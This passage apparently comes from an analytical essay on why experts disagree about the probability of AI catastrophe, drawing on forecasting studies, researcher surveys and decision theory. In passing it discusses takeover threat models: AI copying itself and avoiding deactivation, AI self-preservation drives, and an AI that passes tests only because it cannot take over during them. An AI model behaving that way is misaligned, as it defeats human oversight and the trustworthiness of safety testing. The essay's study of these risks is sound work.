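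At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. Eight weeks later the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

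The study provides little evidence about estimates above 90 percent, because no participant held one. The highest estimate was 65 percent at the start and 55 percent at the end. Moving from the sceptics' 0.12 percent to the concerned group's 20 percent multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 200. Moving from 20 percent to Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent multiplies them by about another 800, and no comparable study has examined that larger gap.

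Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. They and the participants suggested about 250 questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization will conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

The researchers scored this question by how much they expected its answer to close the gap between opponents. In one typical pair, "Blake", a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and "Yael", who was concerned, put it at 22.9 percent. If the answer is yes, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent, widening the gap to about 30 percentage points. If it is no, Yael would come down to 19.4 percent, shrinking the gap to about 19 points. Blake would barely move in either case. After weighting the two answers by how likely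 the pair thought they were, the researchers expected the question to close about 5 percent of the gap, or just over one percentage point.

That 5 percent is easy to misread, because a question can change a forecaster's mind a good deal without narrowing the expected disagreement. Suppose one forecaster is at 20 percent and another is near zero, and they agree that an experiment has an even chance of a worrying result. The first would go to 30 percent after a worrying result and 10 percent after a reassuring one, while the second would stay near zero. The average gap afterwards would still be about 20 points. As long as the same person remains the more worried, a question can narrow the expected gap only if the two disagree about how likely each answer is.

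Different expectations about events before 2030 therefore explain little of the disagreement. Evidence could still persuade people, since the sceptics said they would become more worried if AI systems displayed dangerous abilities. Their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent, if METR reported the abilities described in the question, but they thought there was only a 1 percent chance of such a report.

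Many of these forecasts were also unstable. One question asked people to suppose that AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group treated this as one of the worst possible signs. After about an hour, their median estimate of catastrophe if it happened was 17 percent, lower than before, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

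### Which disaster, and by when

The two groups moved much closer together when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about other events and longer periods.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI has at least one severe effect on a wider list, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
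| AI has at least one severe effect on that list within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 88% | 90% |

The study defines existential catastrophe very strictly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost power to AI, which many p(doom) estimates include. The study's wider list of outcomes adds AI halving the human population and AI making people's lives very poor by their own account. The concerned group's median estimate is 167 times the sceptical group's for existential catastrophe by 2100, but only a third higher for the wider list over a thousand years.

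Some of that agreement is superficial, because the groups fear different items on the list. Sceptics gave a 4 percent chance that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. For AI deliberately causing extinction by then, the median was 0.02 percent among sceptics and 12 percent in the concerned group.

Doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive explain almost none of this gap. Dividing the sceptics' 0.12 percent estimate by the 90 percent chance they give powerful AI raises it only to 0.13 percent, whereas the same step doubled Bengio's estimate.

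The groups disagreed mostly about what happens after powerful AI exists. Many sceptics thought important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and businesses would adopt the technology slowly. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

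The concerned group and the sceptics were just as far apart in their forecasts of economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. Every sceptic's growth forecast was lower than that of every member of the concerned group. These disagreements are about how AI will develop, and people can have them without distrusting long arguments.

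### What AI researchers believe

The AI Impacts survey, the largest of its kind, drew responses in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, 15 percent of those the organizers reached. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that a randomly chosen group of 655 estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within a hundred years. Their median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent.

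The typical AI researcher gives a lower probability of catastrophe than the scientists who say 10 to 20 percent. Still, between 41 and 51 percent of survey respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

The wording of the question affected the estimates more than it should have. Without the hundred-year limit, the median was still 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 percent and their mean was 19.4 percent, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome and so can't be more likely than AI causing it in any way. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers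 asked.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people about to attend an event at Harvard University answered a similar question with a median of about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. They had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had become much more capable.

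Other answers in the AI Impacts survey suggest which premises researchers doubt. For one question, researchers had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities, will exist, and divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was again 5 percent. It should have been higher if researchers gave low estimates mainly because they doubted that such AI would arrive. The comparison is rough, however, because the question formats differed.

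Respondents rated the chance that some advanced AI systems in 2043 will have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median rating was below an even chance. Yet 54 percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Many researchers therefore seem to accept that alignment is difficult without expecting that a failure would lead to an AI that tries to take over.

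For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found two clusters of respondents, one that saw AI as a tool they could control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. The table gives average ratings for four of the statements.

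| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups hardly differ on self-preservation, the strangest of these claims and the one most closely tied to the classical argument. They differ much more on whether people could turn off a badly behaved AI and whether present methods can produce AGI. This is some evidence that experts disagree about particular premises, but the study included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did it.

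Field suggests that many sceptics may not know the arguments. Only 21 percent of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the classical argument's claim that very different goals lead to some of the same subgoals. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

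Field's experiment is a weak test of this explanation. He randomly assigned participants to read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings didn't change opinions significantly more than the news article did. A few minutes of reading can't make up for years of unfamiliarity, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they saw the arguments. The eighty hours the sceptics spent in the institute's study are stronger evidence against that idea.

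About 77 percent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field did not ask them for probabilities, and a person could agree with that statement whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or 99 percent.

### Distrust of long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed a difference between the two groups that goes beyond AI. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that a long chain of things would have to go wrong before everyone died. Three of them named this as their main disagreement with the concerned participants, who gave such arguments more weight. Some of the concerned participants thought, like Soares, that a long chain of things has to go right for humanity to survive.

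This is the best evidence in any of these studies that discounting for argument error matters. But a single discount can't plausibly produce the sceptics' figures. Suppose a sceptic thinks catastrophe is 20 percent likely if the concerned group's reasoning is sound, and impossible if it isn't. To reach 0.12 percent, the sceptic would have to think the reasoning has only a 0.6 percent chance of being sound. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces such a low figure more easily, since six steps with a one-in-three chance each give about 0.14 percent. The doubt at each step could come partly from distrust of long arguments and partly from specific beliefs about robots or governments.

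The AI Impacts survey came closest to measuring how much people trust an argument. It presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. Those odds are hard to reconcile with a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment unless researchers doubt other parts of the classical argument much more.

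None of these studies separated discounting from disagreement about the premises. A study could do so by asking each person how likely the whole argument is to be sound, how likely catastrophe is if the argument is sound and if it isn't, and what their estimate was before they considered anyone else's.

The institute's study shows whose opinions each group trusts. The concerned group would have learned a great deal from hearing that at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, had halved their estimates by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their own estimates at all. For the sceptics, the most informative news would have been that superforecasters had become worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat these changes of mind as signs of new evidence. If so, both groups would learn from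 other people's opinions, but mostly from those of people who already reason as they do.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred: three scores on standard tests of language models, and the gold-medal performance of AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

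| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. For each result, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The four results aren't independent tests, since the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

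The experts' advantage didn't extend to other technologies. Both groups underestimated the price of clean hydrogen and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. A general tendency to expect rapid change would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology.

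Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. This partly supports the sceptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly, though that belief proved wrong for AI. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Considering other people's opinions therefore helps on short-range questions, but it isn't clear that it helps on questions about extinction.

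The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. In the original forecasts, Karger and colleagues had found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme predictions about the distant future but not about the next few years. People may make bolder predictions when nobody can check them soon. The pattern could also follow from the classical argument, in which disaster comes only after AI becomes much more capable than people.

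The superforecasters' errors about the pace of AI should change their timelines much more than their extinction estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and they put the risk of extinction near 0.1 percent because of what they expected to happen afterwards. A score on a mathematics test is very weak evidence of whether AI systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. Earlier arrival should still raise the sceptics' extinction estimates somewhat, because it would leave less time to prepare.

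### Testing near-certainty

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 95 percent likely happen about 95 percent of the time. The superforecasters were 97.7 percent sure that AI would not win an Olympiad gold as early as it did. Well-calibrated forecasters should be wrong about once in 43 forecasts at that confidence, so this one mistake doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated.

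Testing higher levels of confidence takes far more forecasts than anyone has made about AI. Suppose a forecaster claims to be right 99.5 percent of the time when almost certain. If they were really right only 95 percent of the time, they would still have a 14 percent chance of answering 38 independent questions correctly (0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.14). Showing with reasonable confidence that their error rate was below 0.5 percent would take about 600 correct answers in a row. The sceptics' estimate of a 0.12 percent chance of catastrophe implies even greater confidence, and the same test would take nearly 2,500 correct answers.

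These forecasts would also have to resemble forecasts of AI catastrophe. Most research on the accuracy of human judgement covers political events up to two years ahead, and in one large forecasting project the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technology well over the rest of the century.

Extinction forecasts can't be scored fairly even in 2100, because only survivors can score them. The sceptic who put the chance of extinction at 0.12 percent gave survival a 99.88 percent chance, and the worried person who put it at 20 percent gave survival 80 percent. Survival is therefore only about 1.25 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under the worried person's, though it is about 200 times as likely as under a 99.5 percent forecast of extinction. Any survivors will find that the sceptics scored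 best, even if the danger was as great as the others believed.

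## Whether either practice is right for a risk without precedent

Nobody can check extinction forecasts against outcomes, so whether to follow the classical argument or discount it depends on more general rules for forming beliefs. An invented case makes those rules easier to compare. A government adviser has studied an argument that a new technology has a 95 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and she can't find a mistake in it. Nothing like the technology has existed before, so she has no usable reference class. Of the ten experts she trusts, five put the chance at 90 percent and five put it at 5 percent. She has to decide what to believe and, separately, what to recommend.

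### Following the argument

The adviser could accept the estimate of 95 percent. A good inside view already takes account of everything she knows about the technology. If she has weighed that evidence properly, lowering the estimate out of general unease throws some of it away. At 95 percent, the odds of catastrophe are 19 to 1, and at 65 percent they are less than 2 to 1. To justify the change, she would need new evidence that is about ten times as likely if the technology is safe as if it isn't, and unease is rarely such strong evidence.

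Too much caution can also lead people to dismiss good ideas. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, gives examples from his own past. He at first resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, and some people's views about which global catastrophes to worry about most, because both seemed to him to rest on naive chains of logic. He later concluded that people had researched both much more thoroughly than he had realized.

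The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a related view about disagreement. He argues that what people ought to believe depends on what the evidence supports, so someone who has read it correctly can keep their view when an equally capable person disagrees. But people who have reasoned badly usually feel as sure as people who have reasoned well. If the adviser has missed a mistake, Kelly's principle implies that she shouldn't believe 95 percent, but she can't tell that this applies to her.

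### Evidence about the reasoner

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about whether someone has reasoned well. In an example from David Christensen, a doctor diagnoses a patient, and a nurse then tells her that she has been awake for 36 hours. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but tired doctors make more mistakes, so she should be less sure of her diagnosis until she has rechecked it. She can't dismiss the worry because her reasoning seems sound, since it would probably seem sound to a tired doctor even if it weren't.

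The adviser has higher-order evidence too. Suppose she finds from her old notes that 60 percent of the long arguments she couldn't fault turned out to be sound. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent if this argument is sound and 20 percent if it is unsound, her estimate should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 65 percent. Her own record could therefore provide the ten-to-one evidence she needed to justify the change.

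Some predictions about AI have already failed. Karnofsky described one in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. A chart that Bostrom and others used showed AI rising past the level of a chimpanzee and then passing the least and most intelligent humans at almost the same time. Karnofsky considers the chart falsified. He thinks that AI had reached the bottom of the human range by 2023, and that researchers had since had two and a half years to study systems capable enough to be informative but too weak to take over. This is a reason to trust similar reasoning less when it concerns the speed of progress. It is a weaker reason to doubt the claim that AI will have goals nobody intended.

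Another reason for doubt is that people can only compare the explanations they have thought of. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory available without imagining the one that later replaced it. Charles Darwin, for instance, thought that particles from all over a parent's body carried its traits to its offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and offspring might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material.

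The adviser may likewise have reached 95 percent by ruling out every route to safety she could think of. If she sees a 30 percent chance that something nobody has considered will decide the outcome, and puts the risk at 50 percent in that case, her estimate falls to 81.5 percent. Any risk below 95 percent in that case would lower her estimate, so she doesn't have to assume that surprises will be good.

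Discounting requires a track record, which again raises the problem of choosing a reference class. The adviser's old notes may be about tax policy and bridges. If she counts only arguments about new technology, the share that held up might be 40 or 80 percent, which would make her estimate 50 or 80 percent respectively. Stanford's examples are limited in a similar way. They concern fundamental scientific theories, and an argument about how companies and machines behave may be more or less reliable.

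### Doubting the doubt

The adviser's 60 percent figure also came from her own reasoning, so she could doubt it too. This is the regress that troubled Ngo. David Hume described it in 1739 and concluded that it would leave people with no beliefs at all.

Hume's conclusion follows only if every doubt lowers confidence and the reductions don't shrink fast enough. If the adviser cuts her remaining confidence by a tenth at each of twenty steps, she keeps about 12 percent of it (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If she cuts it by a tenth, then a hundredth, then a thousandth and so on, she keeps about 89 percent however long she continues.

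Doubting her figure of 60 percent also doesn't have to lower it. If her reasoning is equally likely to be 40 or 80 percent reliable, the average is still 60 percent, and her estimate of catastrophe remains 65 percent. She should change that estimate only if she has reason to think 60 percent was too high or too low.

GiveWell raises a more practical problem. Someone drunk who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height may know that drink affects their judgement, but if they allow for this by adjusting a number in the argument, they choose the adjustment with the same impaired judgement. Karnofsky thinks it is safer to put an absolute limit on how much such an argument can count. The limit is most useful if the person sets it while sober, but nobody has an equivalent of being sober when setting a limit for arguments about AI.

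### Capping the weight of one argument

A sequence thinker, in Karnofsky's terms, builds a single model of a problem, makes a best guess about each part and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the problem from several perspectives, such as a detailed model, expert opinion and the record of similar plans. The less robust a perspective is, the less it can affect the decision. Karnofsky calls a perspective robust, roughly, if its conclusion would probably survive more information and better thinking.

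Sequence thinkers can also allow for uncertainty, but they do it by adjusting numbers, and a large enough initial estimate can outweigh any adjustment. Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. His sequence thinker cuts the estimated value of the space research by 95 percent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75 percent for doubts about the organization, 80 percent for expert opinion and 95 percent for the record of similar charities. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original figure. The vaccination estimate keeps a quarter of its value, so the space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. Estimates that count every future person can easily be that high. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, however large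 the result.

The adviser might apply this idea by giving equal weight to three estimates of the risk. The first is the 95 percent from the argument, and the second is her experts' average of 47.5 percent. The third is 5 percent, which is her translation of a general expectation that life will go on much as before. The average of the three is 49 percent. If someone strengthened the argument until it supported an estimate of 99.99 percent, her average would rise by less than two points.

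However, Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking produces better decisions, which he distinguishes from producing correct beliefs. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccination charity without deciding how likely space colonization is. Probabilities also can't exceed 100 percent, so one argument can't dominate an average of probabilities the way a huge number can dominate a comparison of charities. In the AI debate, the number that can grow without limit is the size of the loss, which matters only for deciding what to do.

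Capping an argument's weight is also riskier in unfamiliar situations. Karnofsky thinks deep understanding of a subject often requires sequence thinking and allows good predictions where familiar patterns no longer apply. He adds that people get this benefit only if they test their reasoning hard. He also warns that giving weight to whatever seems normal can make people conform to very bad beliefs.

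*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* summarizes an exchange between Karnofsky and Soares that began in late 2022. Soares argued that training an AI to do important scientific research would be dangerous for deep reasons, and he considered a bad result overwhelmingly likely by default. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that he could imagine becoming about 70 percent confident in Soares's view after a lot more thought. He doubted that most people were in a position to be even that confident, or that they should trust Soares or Yudkowsky enough to be certain of danger.

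### Staying between 10 and 90 percent

Karnofsky's published estimates about AI are far from both extremes. In *Success without dignity*, he gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. By 2025 he worked at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and he told 80,000 Hours in an interview that there was about a 50 percent chance of a good outcome even if the world stayed reckless. Both estimates fit a rule of never going below 10 or above 90 percent on such a question. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was even less specific in 2023. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, he was asked for his own estimate and agreed with an interviewer who had said more than 10 and less than 90 percent.

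Under this rule, the adviser would lower her 95 percent to 90, reducing the odds from 19:1 to 9:1. The rule would reduce the odds much more for Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent, which start at 199:1.

Scott Alexander has a separate argument for an upper limit on confidence, which he first used against people who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million. He pointed out that being that sure means expecting only one mistake in a million similar predictions, which would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* at 25 predictions to a page. The test is much easier to pass at 95 percent, which allows one mistake in 20 predictions. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent allows one in 200, or eight pages of predictions, and Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent allows one in 10,000, or 400 pages.

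Alexander cites experiments in which people answered true-or-false questions and said how sure they were. Those who claimed to be 99 percent sure were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and those who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5 percent of the time. The second group's claimed chance of error was 10,000 times lower than the first's, but its actual error rate was only four times lower. In a survey of about 1,400 members of an online community, some 80 were at least 99.9 percent sure that intelligent aliens live elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least that sure that none do. At least 80 of these 250 people, or 32 percent, must be wrong.

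These results are a good reason to distrust the highest and lowest estimates of AI catastrophe, but they can't determine the right figure. Trivia questions have little in common with a subject someone has studied for twenty years. Alexander's test also requires a set of similar predictions, and nobody knows which predictions are similar to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. He accepts extreme confidence when someone has a good model, as with a lottery. Defenders of very high estimates could reply that the classical argument is such a model, but they would then have to show that it has been as reliable as the arithmetic of lotteries.

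The lower limit is harder to defend as a general rule. If the adviser gave every unprecedented disaster at least a 10 percent chance, she would have to give ten independent ones at least a 65 percent chance that one or more would happen (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). She would also have had to put the danger from the Large Hadron Collider at 10 percent or more. The rule makes sense only for questions on which many well-informed people have looked at the arguments and still disagree widely. AI is such a question, but in that case the disagreement justifies the lower limit, and the lack of precedent adds little.

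### A range or no number

The adviser could also decide that no single number describes what she knows. Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities represent a person's belief as a set of probabilities. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a different exact estimate, and the person believes only what all of them agree on. If the estimates on the adviser's committee range from 5 to 95 percent, she believes the risk is above 1 percent but has no view on whether catastrophe is more likely than not.

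Expert opinion does vary this widely. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists estimates ranging from 2 percent to above 90 percent, all from people who already take the risk seriously. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

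A range shows whether an estimate comes from knowledge or ignorance, which a single number does not. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about a technology might both say 50 percent, although an hour's reading could completely change the second person's answer.

But a very wide range can stop people from learning. If the adviser finds evidence that is ten times as likely when the technology is dangerous as when it is safe, her range of 5 to 95 percent narrows only to about 34 to 99.5 percent. If she had started with every probability between 0 and 100 percent, no finite amount of such evidence would narrow the range, because some of the starting probabilities would always be close enough to zero to stay near it.

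The philosopher Adam Elga objects to ranges because of how they guide decisions. Suppose the adviser is offered two bets on whether a claim is true. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. The first bet looks bad if the probability is 95 percent, and the second looks bad if it is 5 percent, so her range allows her to refuse both. But if she took both, she would gain $5 whatever happened. Defenders of ranges can answer that she should consider the two bets together. They still have to say what she should do when she faces a single decision and the estimates in her range support different choices. If she always acts on the worst estimate, she will behave exactly like someone who thinks the probability is 95 percent.

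The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three sources for such an estimate. Insurers use past frequencies, but there are none for AI extinction. Astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids with a well-tested theory, but nobody has one for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, and nobody can measure how good people are at judging such rare events. They recommended policies that would be useful whether the risk is large or negligible.

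Yudkowsky gave similar advice in 2008, when he wrote that people should usually avoid inventing probabilities without a numerical method because "numbers should come from numbers". His later estimate of 99.5 percent doesn't seem to meet that standard.

Governments can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number, because allowing or stopping a project implies a judgment about whether the risk is low enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also counts against anyone who dismisses the risk as tiny, who has no better source for an estimate. Their advice works best for policies that are cheap and useful whatever the risk, and is much less helpful when officials have to choose between stopping a technology and letting it go ahead.

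### What "unprecedented" changes

The lack of precedent weakens both views, but in different ways. It removes the most useful kind of outside view, a count of similar cases. People can still extrapolate broad trends, but the result may depend on how far back they start. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky observed that economic growth since 1900 suggests future growth of a few percent a year. Over the whole of history, growth has been accelerating, and simply extrapolating that trend gives an infinitely large economy at some point this century.

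A lack of precedent is much less of a problem for the outside view of people's reasoning. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, but there are many examples of tired doctors, overconfident forecasters and long arguments that went wrong. Pointing out that the risk has no precedent therefore doesn't show that one's own judgement is less prone to error than usual.

The inside view is weaker when an argument depends on something nobody has observed. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how an AI trained on human approval will behave in very different conditions, and that he saw overconfidence both among people who expect it to stay helpful and among those who expect it to pursue something else. Tests may not settle the question, because an AI that would take over whenever it could might pass every test simply because it can't take over during them. He compares the problem to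 Shakespeare's King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him most, and they behave well only until they have power.

The adviser can allow for this by checking which steps of her argument have precedents. Suppose it has five steps, each 99 percent likely, which gives 95 percent in total. Three concern things people see every day, such as companies racing to beat their competitors. The other two concern machines that nobody has built, and she thinks the evidence justifies only 85 percent for each. The product falls to 70 percent (0.99³ × 0.85² ≈ 0.70), and she then adds whatever risk remains if a step fails. This is better than discounting the whole argument for novelty, because when she gets new evidence about either weak step, she will know which number to change.

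A commenter on *Success without dignity* came to a similar conclusion about the debate as a whole. They thought that general expectations about technology can't settle much, and that the important arguments are about how hard alignment is and how fast AI will improve. They also found it reasonable to think that no researcher yet knows enough about either to be highly confident. If so, the sensible response to novelty is to avoid near-certainty in either direction, which still allows estimates as different as 20 and 80 percent.

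### When 10 and 95 percent recommend different actions

It can be sensible to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is only 30 percent. An adviser can likewise recommend stopping a technology because a catastrophe would be so terrible, without believing that one is probable.

Suppose she has only two options, to continue or to stop for good. If the technology succeeds, the world gains G, and if it causes a catastrophe, the world loses L. Stopping leaves things as they are. With a probability p of catastrophe, stopping is better when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

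p × L > (1 − p) × G, which is the same as p > G / (G + L).

| How bad catastrophe is compared with the gain from success | Stop if the risk is above | At 10% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% | Continue | Stop |
| 4 times as large | 20% | Continue | Stop |
| 9 times as large | 10% | Either | Stop |
| 19 times as large | 5% | Stop | Stop |
| 99 times as large | 1% | Stop | Stop |

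A 5 percent risk would justify shutting down the field, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, only if human extinction would be at least 19 times as bad as success would be good. Many people would accept that it is, especially if they count future generations. For them, a 10 percent risk and a 95 percent risk lead to the same choice between shutting down and continuing. The choice differs only if extinction would be less than nine times as bad as success would be good.

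Someone who thinks mainly of their own interests might use a much lower ratio. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some people in AI would probably accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business ever. Arguing with them about whether the risk is 10 or 20 percent wouldn't address the main disagreement, which is about how much risk is acceptable for a given gain.

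The choice changes when trying to stop has a downside and might not work. Suppose success is worth 1, catastrophe −19 and stopping 0. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.9 − 1.9 = −1 at a 10 percent risk, and 0.05 − 18.05 = −18 at 95 percent. Suppose also that trying to negotiate a worldwide halt loses 0.5 whether or not it works, has a 10 percent chance of working, and changes nothing else if it fails. At a 10 percent risk, the attempt prevents an expected loss of only 0.1, so it isn't worthwhile. At 95 percent it prevents an expected loss of 1.8, so it is worthwhile. The right action therefore depends on which estimate is used, even though both imply that the world would be better off stopping. If the halt had a 60 percent chance of working, the attempt would be worthwhile at either estimate.

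A single company has much less chance of stopping the technology. Karnofsky, whose family has a large financial stake in Anthropic, expects that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries left the industry. If a company's withdrawal also caused a loss of 0.5 and had a 2 percent chance of stopping the technology, it would not be worthwhile even at a 95 percent risk, because it would prevent an expected loss of only 0.36. This calculation leaves out any influence the withdrawal might have on governments or other companies, and anyone who rejects Karnofsky's premise will get a different answer.

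How people should respond to a high p(doom) also depends on how likely a halt is to work. An estimate of 95 percent is a reason not to try if nobody could stop the technology, but a reason to persuade people if they could stop it and won't bother. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a single figure hides this difference. They warn on the If Anyone Builds It site that high estimates could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people would give up on preventing a disaster they could have prevented.

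The choice is different again if people can make the technology safer while they continue to build it. Suppose a research programme would double the odds of survival. At a 10 percent risk, the chance of survival rises from 90 to 94.7 percent, and at a 95 percent risk it rises from 5 to 9.5 percent. These gains are almost the same, but the gain at a 50 percent risk is much larger, from 50 to 67 percent. Karnofsky argues similarly, without numbers, in *Success without dignity* that extra effort is most valuable when the future could go many different ways.

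Some precautions make sense across nearly the whole range of risk estimates. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that companies should make their systems hard to steal, because almost all the detailed stories he wrote in which AI turns out well required that nobody steal a powerful system. He also thinks people with very different worries should be able to agree on measuring how dangerous a system is before releasing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could support measures like these without accepting anyone's p(doom). A permanent worldwide halt would be much harder to justify to someone who thinks the risk might be negligible.
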